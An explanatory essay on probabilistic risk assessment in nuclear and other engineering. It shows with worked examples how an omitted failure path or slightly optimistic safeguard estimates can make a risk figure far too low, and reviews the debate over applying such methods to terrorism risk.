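# Missed failure paths and optimistic safeguard estimates in probabilistic risk assessment

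## How a probabilistic risk assessment produces its number

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will fail. Its best-known users are the nuclear and space industries, where the worst accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency from past records. For a meltdown at a particular reactor, the analyst instead lists the ways it could happen, estimates how often each would occur from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people, and combines the results into one number.

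A failure path is one complete way for the accident to happen. It consists of an initiating event, which is a disturbance such as a pipe break or the loss of outside power, followed by the failure of every safeguard that should have stopped the accident. A safeguard can be a machine, a procedure or a person. Since a single path is enough to cause the accident, the accuracy of the number depends on whether the list contains every path that matters and whether the estimates for the listed paths are about right. Both are hard to check, and an analyst can get either wrong without any visible sign. How much such a mistake changes the total depends on how the total is calculated, which is mostly by multiplication and addition.

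### Three questions

The US National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) breaks the question "What is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? This way of putting it goes back to Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 defined risk as the whole set of answers:

R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}c

Here Sᵢ is one scenario, Lᵢ its likelihood and Xᵢ its consequences. The subscript c, which is easy to overlook, stands for "complete". The set must contain all the scenarios, or at least all the important ones, to represent the risk. An analyst can gather evidence about any S, L or X in the set, but the c is a claim that no important scenario is missing from it.

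Reactor analysts answer the questions in stages. A Level 1 assessment produces the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the reactor's fuel. Level 2 traces the release of radioactive material from the containment building, and Level 3 estimates the resulting injuries, deaths and economic losses. At Level 1 the consequence is always core damage, so analysts only need to list the paths that lead to it and estimate a frequency for each.

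### Where the method came from

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, had long wanted such a number. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the earlier attempts. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The AEC had only a poll of experts for the probability, which they put at around one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that nobody knew the real figure or ever would.

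An update in the mid-1960s went worse. One contractor had little operating data and could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, based partly on judgement and partly on failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion. The regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish them.

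These attempts lacked a disciplined way of building up from components to a whole plant. Bell Labs had devised one, the fault tree, in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try it on reactors. The work took three years and 60 people, and cost about four million dollars. By the time it ended, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over from the AEC as regulator. The NRC published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call by its report number, WASH-1400. The NRC counts it as the first full-scope use of PRA.

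Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The result surprised even Rasmussen. Two years earlier, before he had done much fault-tree work, he had given the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences. People in the field also generally expected the chance of a meltdown to be one in a million. Wellock attributes the difference to small pipe breaks, human error, and common-cause failures, in which one shared cause disables several safeguards at once. Rasmussen's study, the first full PRA, thus identified failure paths that experts had been underrating. It also drew fierce criticism, and the NRC partly rejected it in 1979, the year the accident at Three Mile Island first seriously tested its predictions.

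### Following a disturbance forward

A probabilistic risk assessment starts with a list of initiating events. The NRC study sorted them into two broad groups, loss-of-coolant accidents and transients. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a rupture lets the cooling water escape. A transient is any other condition that requires the reactor to shut down, from routine refuelling to a failure of the power grid. The reactor is still dangerous after shutdown because the radioactive fragments in the fuel keep giving off heat for a long time, and that heat must be removed.

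For each initiating event the analyst then draws an event tree. The tree begins with the disturbance and moves forward in time, and it forks at every safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure. Take a broken pipe. If the emergency cooling starts, the branch ends there with the fuel intact. If it does not, the core melts, and the next forks concern the systems that keep radioactivity inside the building. A tree with k safeguards can have as many as 2ᵏ endings, most of them harmless. Every branch that ends in the accident is a failure path, and its frequency is the product of its parts:

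frequency of a path = f × p₁ × p₂ × …

where f is the number of times a year that the initiating event occurs and each p is the chance that a safeguard fails when called on. Strictly, as Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, point out, each p has to be conditional on everything earlier in the path. The figure needed for a pump is its chance of failing given that the pipe has already burst, which may be a good deal higher than its chance of failing on an ordinary day.

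An invented plant with ten listed paths can illustrate the sizes involved. Each path begins with a different initiating event that occurs 0.1 times a year, and each has two safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands. We assume for now that the failure of one safeguard does not make the failure of the other more likely.

Follow one of the ten disturbances through its tree. It turns up about once a decade. The first safeguard stops it 99 times out of 100, so it gets past that point 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. The second safeguard stops 99 out of 100 of those. What is left is

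0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year,

or once in 100,000 years.

That calculation shows why the method is attractive. It multiplies numbers that engineers can measure to estimate one that they cannot. They can observe a disturbance that happens every ten years somewhere in a fleet of plants, and they can test a safeguard a few hundred times to see whether it really fails once in 100 tries. Nobody can observe something that happens once in 100,000 years, so nobody can check the result against experience at that plant.

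### Taking a safeguard apart

Often even the 0.01 can't be based on a failure record, because the safeguard is a system of many parts that has rarely or never failed as a whole. Analysts then estimate it with a fault tree, which works backward from a failure, whereas an event tree works forward from a cause. The analyst writes the failure at the top ("emergency cooling does not start"), lists its possible immediate causes, does the same for each of those causes, and continues down to events with usable data, such as a valve that sticks or an operator who misses a step.

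Two kinds of junction hold the tree together. Under an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough to cause the event above. Under an AND gate, all of them have to happen. For two events A and B the formulas are

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If A and B are independent, the second formula becomes P(A) × P(B). An OR gate represents a chain of parts that must all work, and each added part raises the probability of failure. Adding a backup creates an AND gate and lowers that probability, often steeply. The size of the reduction depends on how independent the two failures are. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe the extreme case in which B fails whenever A does. The probability of losing both is then P(A), the same as without the backup.

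A real fault tree is large, and the same component can appear in several places, so analysts reduce it to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of events that together cause the failure at the top of the tree, but would not if any one of them were removed. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, works through the example of an automatic safety function with seven components. One detection channel fails if sensor 1, sensor 2 or the logic unit fails. A second channel fails if sensor 3 or a relay fails. The whole function is lost if both channels fail, or if both valves that act on the signal fail. Pairing each of the three ways to lose the first channel with each of the two ways to lose the second gives six minimal cut sets, and the failure of both valves is the seventh.

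| Minimal cut set | Chance that both parts have failed |
|---|---|
| Both valves | 0.0000429 |
| Sensor 1 and sensor 3 | 0.00000077 |
| Sensor 2 and sensor 3 | 0.00000077 |
| Logic unit and sensor 3 | 0.00000049 |
| Sensor 1 and relay | 0.0000000004 |
| Sensor 2 and relay | 0.0000000004 |
| Logic unit and relay | 0.0000000003 |
| Whole function | 0.0000450 |

The pair of valves accounts for about 95 per cent of the total. If the three cut sets that include the relay were each a thousand times more likely, the total would rise by less than 3 per cent. It is normal for a few entries to dominate like this. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10 to 20 per cent of the basic events contribute significantly. Analysts can therefore safely drop the smallest entries, if they really are tiny, but the total depends mostly on a few estimates.

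In a full PRA, software links the fault trees to the branches of the event trees and calculates cut sets for the entire plant. Each cut set describes one failure path in full detail, listing an initiating event and the specific component failures and human errors that let it lead to an accident. A model of a system like the Space Shuttle can have tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees. The example plant has ten cut sets with three members each.

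### Adding the paths up

The accident happens if at least one path succeeds. With n independent paths of probability p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and so

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Multiply the brackets out and the result is the plain sum p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, minus the products of pairs, plus the products of triples, and so on. When every p is small the products are far smaller still, and the sum alone will do:

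P(at least one) ≈ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Reliability engineers call this the rare-event approximation. For the example plant, it gives 10 × 0.00001 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident in 10,000 years. A frequency per year and a probability within one year are different quantities, but at this size they are nearly equal. The exact formula gives 0.0000999955, so the approximation is off by less than one part in 20,000. It becomes inaccurate when the total is not small. Ten paths with a chance of 0.1 each add up to 1, which would mean certainty, while the exact answer is about 0.65.

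Jahanian shows that adding the probabilities of the paths never gives less than the true chance that at least one of them occurs, even when the paths share components and so are not independent. Analysts rightly call this sum conservative, but it covers only the listed paths, and the plant can also fail in ways that are not on the list.

At a rate of one accident in 10,000 years, a single plant has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of an accident over 40 years of operation, but a hundred such plants would average one accident a century. The NRC study scaled its own figure in the same way, from one in 20,000 per year for one reactor to one in 200 per year for the hundred reactors expected to be running by about 1980.

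### What the uncertainty range covers

A PRA normally gives a range around its result, but the range usually reflects only part of how wrong the result might be. In its 2017 guidance on PRAs, the NRC distinguishes uncertainty about the input numbers, about the model, and about whether the list of failure paths is complete.

Parameter uncertainty is statistical uncertainty about the input numbers. Suppose a safeguard in the example plant has failed 3 times in 300 tests. The best estimate of its failure rate is 0.01, but a true rate of 0.002 or nearly 0.03 could also have produced that record. The analyst therefore gives each input a spread of plausible values. A computer draws one value for each input, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the totals is the published range.

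The NRC singles out an error that can occur even in this part, which is drawing failure rates separately for components of the same type. If both safeguards on a path use the same type of valve, and the valve's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019, the average rate is still 0.01. But both safeguards share whichever rate is correct, so the probability that both fail is the square of that rate, which averages 0.000181 instead of 0.0001. An analyst who draws the two rates separately will put the path at little more than half its correct average frequency.

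Model uncertainty arises when there are several reasonable ways to model something and experts don't agree on which is right. In a standard example, engineers disagree about how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave once they lose cooling. There is similar uncertainty about whether a given emergency requires one pump or two, and about almost any method for estimating the probability of human error. A few large studies have run several models and weighted them by credibility, but according to the NRC, the usual practice is to pick one model.

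Two models of the same system can give very different results. Wellock recounts a dispute from around 1969 over how often a reactor would fail to shut down. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in a thousand demands, allowing for shared causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A defect of that kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. General Electric, which built reactors, claimed odds of less than one in 400 trillion. The two figures differ by more than eleven powers of ten, and it is hard to believe that any honest range for General Electric's inputs would have produced Epler's estimate. The boundaries between the three kinds are not sharp, and this case arguably belongs under completeness as well, since a shared cause that the analyst leaves out is a missing path.

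Completeness is the share of the true total risk that comes from listed paths. Uncertainty about it comes partly from known omissions and partly from unknown ones. Analysts often knowingly leave out earthquakes, accidents while the reactor is shut down, or the effects of ageing or of a badly run organisation. In 2014 the National Research Council noted that only a few American plants had PRAs that covered external floods or the risks of low-power and shutdown operation. For a known gap, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts a bounding analysis, which shows that the missing item would not matter much even under pessimistic assumptions. Analysts can't do this for a path nobody has thought of, so for those the NRC relies on safety margins, which means building the plant stronger than the calculation requires.

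The NRC calls methods for parameter uncertainty "fairly mature", while analysts typically do not handle the other two kinds "in such a formal manner". The range therefore tends to cover the input numbers and little else. All the thousands of runs use the same trees and the same list, so an unlisted path has a frequency of zero in every run and affects neither the middle of the range nor its width. If the analyst of the example plant reports 0.0001 a year, give or take a factor of five, the true figure lies between 0.00002 and 0.0005 only if the ten paths are the only ones that matter and the trees describe them correctly. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, criticize the field in general for the same problem. They argue that putting numbers into the model implicitly assumes that it is complete, although it includes only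 the known causes of accidents, which for a new system can be a small fraction of them all.

In 1975 the NRC study team gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in each direction. The team conceded that there was no way to prove it had considered every accident sequence, but judged it unlikely that it had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk. Part of its reasoning was that it had identified all the significant sources of radioactivity at a plant, and that a large release could occur only if the fuel melted. This is a good argument that a large release requires melted fuel, but a much weaker one that the team had found all the ways the fuel could melt.

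Stamatelatos and colleagues write that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. As a rule of thumb, they call a result of one in a billion or lower "fictitious" and say it generally means that the tree omits more likely ways for the failure to occur. General Electric's figure for the shutdown system was about 400,000 times lower than one in a billion.

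## What one missing failure path does to the total

Suppose the example plant has an eleventh failure path that its analyst never listed. It starts as often as the others, 0.1 times a year, but it has only one safeguard, which fails once in 100 demands. The path therefore leads to an accident

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year,

or once in a thousand years. The ten listed paths together come to 0.0001 a year. The true total is therefore 0.0011, eleven times the reported figure. The list contains ten of the eleven paths, yet its completeness is only about 9 per cent.

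Over 40 years of operation, the plant has about a 4 per cent chance of an accident, while the report implies 0.4 per cent. A hundred such plants would average eleven accidents a century instead of one. The analyst's uncertainty range does not cover the difference, because its upper limit is five times the reported figure, or only 0.0005 a year.

Now give the omitted path two safeguards, like the other ten. It adds 0.00001 a year and the true total becomes 0.00011, which is 10 per cent more than reported and well inside the range. The analyst would have to miss a hundred paths of this kind to do as much damage as the one with a single safeguard. The number of omissions therefore says little about the size of the error. An analyst who has found 99 per cent of the failure paths may have found nearly all of the risk or hardly any of it. (A path that is on the list at 0.00001 a year, but really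 occurs 0.001 times a year, distorts the total by almost as much.)

### Reducing only the known risks

Suppose the owner now spends heavily to make every listed path at the plant ten times rarer. The reported total falls by 90 per cent, from 0.0001 to 0.00001, but the true total falls by only about 8 per cent, from 0.0011 to 0.00101.

A second safeguard on the eleventh path would have done far more, cutting the true total by 90 per cent to 0.00011 with no change to the ten listed paths. Yet the reported estimate would have ended up slightly higher than the original claim, even though the plant had become ten times safer. On discovering the path, the analyst would have had to raise the estimate from 0.0001 to 0.0011, and the repair would then have brought it down to 0.00011.

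By the same arithmetic, the unlisted path's share of the total grows as a plant improves. Suppose the plant began with one safeguard on each listed path, its owner later added the second, and the tenfold improvement came last. The eleventh path stays at 0.001 a year throughout.

| Stage | Reported total per year | True total per year | Unlisted share of true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safeguard on each listed path | 0.01 | 0.011 | 9% |
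| Two safeguards on each listed path | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 91% |
| Each listed path ten times rarer again | 0.00001 | 0.00101 | 99% |

At the first stage, omitting the eleventh path barely changes the total. By the last stage, that path accounts for nearly all the risk, and the reported figure is too low by a factor of about a hundred. The path's frequency stays the same throughout, and the true total can't fall below it however much the other ten are improved. A very low estimate therefore needs a much more complete list of failure paths than a higher one does. This is consistent with the rule of thumb from Stamatelatos and colleagues that a result of one in a billion is "fictitious".

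An omission can also mislead an owner about where to spend money. In the example plant's report, each listed path accounts for 10 per cent of the risk, but its true share is under 1 per cent. Everett and Dezfuli warn that a conventional analysis may not identify the subsystems that dominate a system's total risk.

### Why omissions all push the same way

Some estimates for the listed paths will be too high and others too low, so in a sum of ten terms the errors partly cancel. Omissions can't cancel in this way, because no failure path has a negative frequency. Leaving one out lowers the total, though only slightly if the path is negligible.

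Everett and Dezfuli add an event called "unknown failure causes" to the fault tree and join it to the known causes with an OR gate. An extra event under an OR gate cannot make failure less likely, so the total probability of failure is never lower than the probability from known causes alone. They also treat the unknown causes as independent of the known ones, reasoning that engineers have studied the known causes well, so any that remain unknown probably have little to do with them. That assumption may be too generous, but the total cannot fall below the known part even if it is wrong.

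The reported figure can still be too high if the analyst has overestimated the listed paths, and Everett and Dezfuli allow for this in their calculations. Omitting a safeguard also raises the estimate, for example when an analyst gives no credit to an operator who would probably have noticed the problem. But ordinary caution does not make up for a large missing path. If the analyst of the example plant doubled the estimate for every listed path, the total would be 0.0002. To make up for the missing eleventh path, the analyst would have to overstate the other ten by a factor of eleven.

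*Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000) examines the risk assessments that American nuclear plants had prepared for their regulator. According to Lochbaum, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, the analysts assumed that plants had no design problems, that ageing did no damage and that the reactor's pressure vessel could not fail. He says they also counted only damage to the reactor core and ignored the used fuel in storage pools. Each of these assumptions removes failure paths and so lowers the total risk estimate.

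Lochbaum cites more than a thousand reported violations of safety requirements a year and hundreds of reported design problems as evidence against these assumptions. Those counts show that the assumptions were false, but not how much risk was missing, since a violation or a design fault may contribute to no important failure path.

### How well guarded an unlisted path is likely to be

The eleventh path's single safeguard was an assumption of the example, but there is reason to expect unlisted paths in real systems to be poorly guarded too, because engineers usually add a safeguard after they have identified a path that needs one. The paths on a finished list are well guarded partly because somebody listed them. If the analyst had listed the eleventh path, it would have appeared in the results at 0.001 a year, ten times the other paths put together, and the owner would have had a strong reason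 to fix it.

Everett and Dezfuli write that the scenarios analysts miss typically involve organizational problems, or complex interactions that may have little to do with how engineers intended the parts to work together. For instance, insulating foam from the Space Shuttle's fuel tank struck and punctured Columbia's wing. Designers who don't expect one part to affect another have no reason to put a barrier between them.

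However, unlisted paths may have some safeguards. If nothing stopped the eleventh path, it would cause an accident about once a decade and would soon be on the list. Operating experience removes the worst omissions in this way, and it does so faster when there are more plants. A hundred identical plants accumulate 1,000 plant-years in a decade. A path that they all share, with a frequency of 0.01 a year at each plant, would on average have caused ten accidents, so a record with no accidents practically rules it out. At 0.001 a year the average is one accident, and there is about a 37 per cent chance that none has happened, so the same record would leave the eleventh path quite possible. A new system has even less evidence of this kind, and Everett and Dezfuli regard incompleteness as a particular challenge early in a system's life.

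Some safeguards also work against causes that nobody foresaw. An operator who sees the water level falling can add water without knowing why it is falling. Similarly, the containment building around a reactor can help even when the core has melted for a reason nobody listed. A Level 2 assessment, as Lochbaum explains, takes core damage as given.

Suppose the example plant has a containment that fails one time in ten after a core melt. The true frequency of a radioactive release is then 0.00011 a year, 90 per cent lower than the 0.0011 for the melt itself. The tenfold improvement to the ten listed paths cut the true melt frequency by 8 per cent. Because the containment reduces releases from listed and unlisted paths alike, the analyst's estimate would be 0.00001 a year, still too low by a factor of eleven.

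This calculation assumes that the unforeseen event leaves the containment working as well as usual, which would be false for an explosion that both melted the core and cracked the containment building. General-purpose safeguards therefore weaken the claim that unlisted paths are poorly guarded, but don't refute it, because unlisted paths have only those safeguards, while listed paths usually also have ones designed for them.

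### When an opponent chooses the path

Whether a pipe bursts does not depend on how well the plant can withstand it, but a burglar, spy or terrorist can look for the weakest point first. Omitting a failure path therefore has a different effect when the threat is deliberate.

Take a building with ten known ways in, where the guards on each stop 99 of every 100 attempts. One attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If intruders make one attempt on each of the ten, the chance that at least one gets in is

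1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096,

or 9.6 per cent. Now add an eleventh way in that the owner does not know about and nobody guards. An intruder who picks one of the eleven at random gets in 10 per cent of the time, mostly by hitting on the open one. An intruder who has already found the open route gets in every time.

If the owner makes the ten known routes ten times harder to get through, the random intruder's chance of getting in falls from 10 to 9.2 per cent, a relative reduction of 8 per cent, which is about the same as at the example plant. An intruder who has found the open route is just as likely to get in as before.

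Every accident path adds to the total in proportion to how often chance leads to it. The risk from an opponent depends instead on the best route they know, and so on how long and how well they search. If an intruder has a 5 per cent chance each month of finding the open route, the chance that they have found it after two years is about 71 per cent. The owner can't learn that figure by testing the guards on the ten known routes.

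### The dispute over terrorism risk

Whether PRA can deal with such opponents became a practical question after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The national laboratories proposed PRA as a way to assess terrorism risk, and a simple formula became common:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage. The first two terms closely resemble the formula for a failure path, with the attack as the initiating event and the defences as the safeguards.

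Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose a site is unguarded on half of all nights and attackers come on half of all nights. An analyst who multiplies the two averages expects a successful attack on 25 per cent of nights. But if the attackers watch the site and come only when it is unguarded, they will succeed on 50 per cent. Cox proposed that the defender instead predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose accordingly.

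A National Academies committee reached a similar view of the DHS's 2006 bioterrorism assessment in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008). The assessment was a large event tree that treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage an attack would do. The committee wanted to replace those random events with decisions in which the terrorist picks the branch with the greatest expected damage. It recommended against basing decisions on the 2006 assessment until the DHS had corrected the faults.

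Ezell and four co-authors defended probabilistic methods in 2010. As their critics quote them, they assumed that "all probabilities are conditional on our current state of knowledge", whether the subject is an earthquake or a terrorist. On this view, a probability describes what the analyst knows, so it can be assigned to a person's choice as well as to a pipe failure. Expected loss is then a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Ezell also argued that intelligence analysts already account for what terrorists know when they estimate the chance of an attack.

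Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that an opponent's choice can depend on the estimate. Suppose the defender's experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they are probably too difficult. The attacker then chooses the middle one, so the two attacks the experts ranked most likely have a probability of zero. A different attacker might choose whatever the experts rank highest, so any ranking, even a random one, would prove correct.

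The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of methods for assessing terrorism risk, answers that this kind of criticism assumes attackers know how the defender assigned the probabilities. That is a fair reply to the example of the five attacks, but it does not work against another example from Brown and Cox, in which the defender keeps the whole analysis secret.

In that example an attacker can carry out attack A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, which would reduce the deaths there to 100,000, or both targets partly, which would reduce the deaths to 200,000 at either target. A conventional analyst reasons that the attacker will choose B, gives A a probability of zero and protects only B.

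But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether attacking B would work. There is a 40 per cent chance that it would not, and then the attacker turns to A, which is undefended. Under Brown and Cox's assumptions, the expected deaths are:

| What the attacker can find out first | Protect B only | Protect both partly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
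| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The conventional answer is right in the top row and wrong in the other two. The analyst listed Attack A but gave it a probability of zero, which has the same effect on the calculation as omitting it. Because the defender may not know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend the choice whose worst case is least bad, which here is protecting both targets.

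This example counts more against the usual way of applying Ezell's general principle than against the principle itself. If defenders knew what the attacker could find out, they could calculate sensible probabilities from it, which in the middle row are 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A. Brown and Cox accept that such modelling is possible, and that protecting only B would be right if the attacker's research could shift the odds only slightly. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often defenders know enough about their opponents' information, and Brown and Cox think they often don't.

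Another of their invented examples shows how good records can mislead a defender who lacks such knowledge. Attack A has succeeded in 505 of 1,100 attempts (46 per cent) and attack B in 110 of 1,011 (11 per cent), so the defender sensibly decides to strengthen the defences against A. But the attackers know that their elite members made most of the attempts at A. Those members succeeded in 500 of 1,000 attempts at A and 10 of 11 at B, while ordinary members succeeded in 5 of 100 at A and 100 of 1,000 at B. B is about twice as likely to succeed for both groups, so a defence that drives attackers from A to B would roughly double their success rate.

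Ezell responded in a letter that toy examples do not prove that the alternative methods would work on real terrorism problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, and the counterexample refutes the claim that the formula reliably sets priorities. But it doesn't show how often the formula fails in practice, or that the proposed replacements do better, so Ezell's question about real problems remains open.

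Brown and Cox argued that nobody, including intelligence analysts, can account for what terrorists know when the terrorists know more. They also cited research by Tetlock that, by their summary, found expert forecasts of political and military events slightly less useful than random guesses. This result may not apply to analysts with access to secret intelligence.

The alternatives also have weaknesses. *Danger Zone* notes that models based on game theory, the mathematics of choices among opponents, often assume that each side has complete information and behaves rationally. *In the Opponent's Shoes*, by Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, also questions the standard assumption that terrorists are fully rational.

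These models also share PRA's problem with unlisted paths. In one design that the National Academies committee presented, the defender chooses the defences that minimize the worst damage an attacker can then do, but the attacker can choose only from the attacks that the analyst has entered. The model therefore corrects the assumption that attackers pick among the ten known routes at random, but it still omits the open eleventh route, as an event tree would. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) proposes generating an "exhaustive set of plausible threat scenarios" from the basic characteristics of a target. Even a systematic method like this can generate only scenarios that involve the characteristics and types of attack it starts from.

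The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. It called this a relatively inexpensive way to learn what decision makers have overlooked about their opponents. A red team can find routes missing from the model, but it can't show that it has found them all. The committee pointed out that such exercises reveal weaknesses without showing how to divide a budget among them.

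Analysts still use probabilities for intelligent opponents, but they pay more attention to how the opponent may change. In the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), a later committee called it "philosophically suitable" to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which does not require multiplying the three. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis* (2024), part of a study of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, still calculates the probability of a scenario as a chain of conditional probabilities, but allows for changes in the adversary and the technology over time. Bryant's *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (2025) applies a probabilistic tree method to cyberattacks on weapon systems.

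Brown and Cox would put less effort into guessing where an attack will come and more into resilience, which means designing systems to keep working, or recover quickly, after many kinds of disruption. For a power grid, they argue, the important question is whether losing a substation could cause a widespread blackout, not just whether somebody will attack it. Spare capacity that prevents the blackout is a general-purpose safeguard, like a reactor's containment building, because it helps whether the substation fails from a storm, a worn part or an attack by a route nobody had listed.

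## How small errors about safeguards become a large error in the total

An analyst who lists every failure path can still get the total badly wrong by being slightly too confident about the safeguards. Suppose a system has 100 independent ways to fail during its lifetime, and the analyst believes that the safeguards block each of them 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is

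1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.095,

or 9.5 per cent. If the safeguards really block each one 99 per cent of the time, the chance is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63,

or 63 per cent. The system goes from probably working to probably failing, although each of the hundred judgements was wrong by less than one percentage point.

If an analyst assumes that a safeguard works 99.9 per cent of the time when it actually works 99 per cent of the time, it will fail ten times as often as the analyst expected. The total depends on those failures, so the error matters even though the two percentages look close. Test records are often too short to reveal it. A safeguard that works 99.9 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of passing 100 tests in a row, but one that works 99 per cent of the time still has a 37 per cent chance. The less reliable safeguard's chance of passing every test falls below 5 per cent only after about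 300 tests.

Small errors grow inside each path, where the analyst multiplies several of them together. The number of paths did not magnify the error here. Each path was ten times more likely than the analyst believed, and the total rose by a smaller factor only because a probability can't exceed 1. When accidents are rare, as at the example plant, an error of the same factor in every path produces an error of that factor in the total, whether there are ten paths or a thousand. A long list of paths also does harm by giving the analyst more chances to make one very large error.

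### How errors multiply within a path

If every safeguard fails k times as often as the analyst believes, a path with m safeguards is kᵐ times likelier than the estimate. Suppose the safeguards at the example plant fail three times in 100 demands instead of once. Each path then leads to an accident

0.1 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.00009 times a year,

nine times the analyst's figure, and the total rises from 0.0001 to 0.0009. The analyst thought that each safeguard worked 99 per cent of the time, and it worked 97 per cent of the time.

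| Each safeguard fails | Path with one safeguard | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as often as believed | 1.5 times likelier | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 2 times as often | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 times as often | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |

Adding safeguards therefore makes a plant safer but its risk estimate less accurate. If the owner adds a third safeguard of the same quality to every path, the true total falls from 0.0009 to 0.000027. The analyst, still assuming one failure in 100, reports a fall from 0.0001 to 0.000001. The estimate goes from nine times too low to 27 times too low.

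A factor of three can come from something as ordinary as a late inspection. A presentation by the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), which works for the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the usual formula for a device whose failures stay hidden until someone tests it:

p = λ × T/2

If a safeguard has λ hidden failures a year and is tested every T years, the probability p that it is broken when needed is about λT/2, because a device that breaks at a random moment stays broken for half the interval on average. With λ = 0.02 and a test every year, p is 0.01. If the plant lets the interval slip to three years, p rises to 0.03. A plant that postpones one test has probably postponed others.

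For a human safeguard, analysts replace p with an error probability. The laboratory warned of "optimistic claims, especially for human reliability", and of figures that don't account for the site and the circumstances. Such optimism is likely to affect many safeguards at once, because one team usually estimates all of them. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, note that an analyst's beliefs about the reliability of equipment, people and the organization as a whole can affect the model.

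Splitting an event into parts has the same effect as adding safeguards. Suppose an operator overfills a fuel tank only after misreading the delivery note, skipping the level check and failing to notice the gauge. An analyst who gives each slip one chance in 20 predicts one overfill in 8,000 deliveries. If each slip really has one chance in ten, the true rate is one in 1,000. The analyst underestimated the chance of each slip by a factor of two, and so underestimated the chance of an overfill by a factor of eight.

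Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, found this practice in real calculations. LOPA is simpler than PRA but also multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probabilities of the safeguards. After an overfilled petrol tank led to the explosion at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005, operators of similar sites sent HSE their analyses, and the reviewers examined seven of them in detail. Some analysts had split initiating events into parts and multiplied the probabilities as if the parts were independent, which the reviewers thought could have made the frequencies "unrealistically low". Most of the analyses used some unsuitable or highly uncertain data, and human error dominated several of the figures.

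The reviewers had only the documents and no accident record to compare them with, so they could not tell how far off the frequencies were. They noted that the consultants who did most of the studies had generally recommended high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling anyway. The low figures may therefore have done less harm than they could have.

Only one of the seven analyses included a sensitivity study, in which the analyst changes an input to see how much the result moves, and it varied only one input. Varying one input at a time can be falsely reassuring. At the example plant, raising the failure probability of one safeguard from 0.01 to 0.03 raises the total from 0.0001 to 0.00012, or 20 per cent. The analyst could repeat this for each of the 20 safeguards, get 20 per cent every time, and conclude that the total is robust, even though raising all 20 probabilities together would multiply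 it by nine.

Excessive caution multiplies in the same way. If the analyst assumes that every safeguard fails three times as often as it really does, the estimate for each path with two safeguards is nine times too high, and the owner may spend money on a very small risk. Multiplication therefore magnifies any consistent bias in the analyst's assumptions, whether too high or too low.

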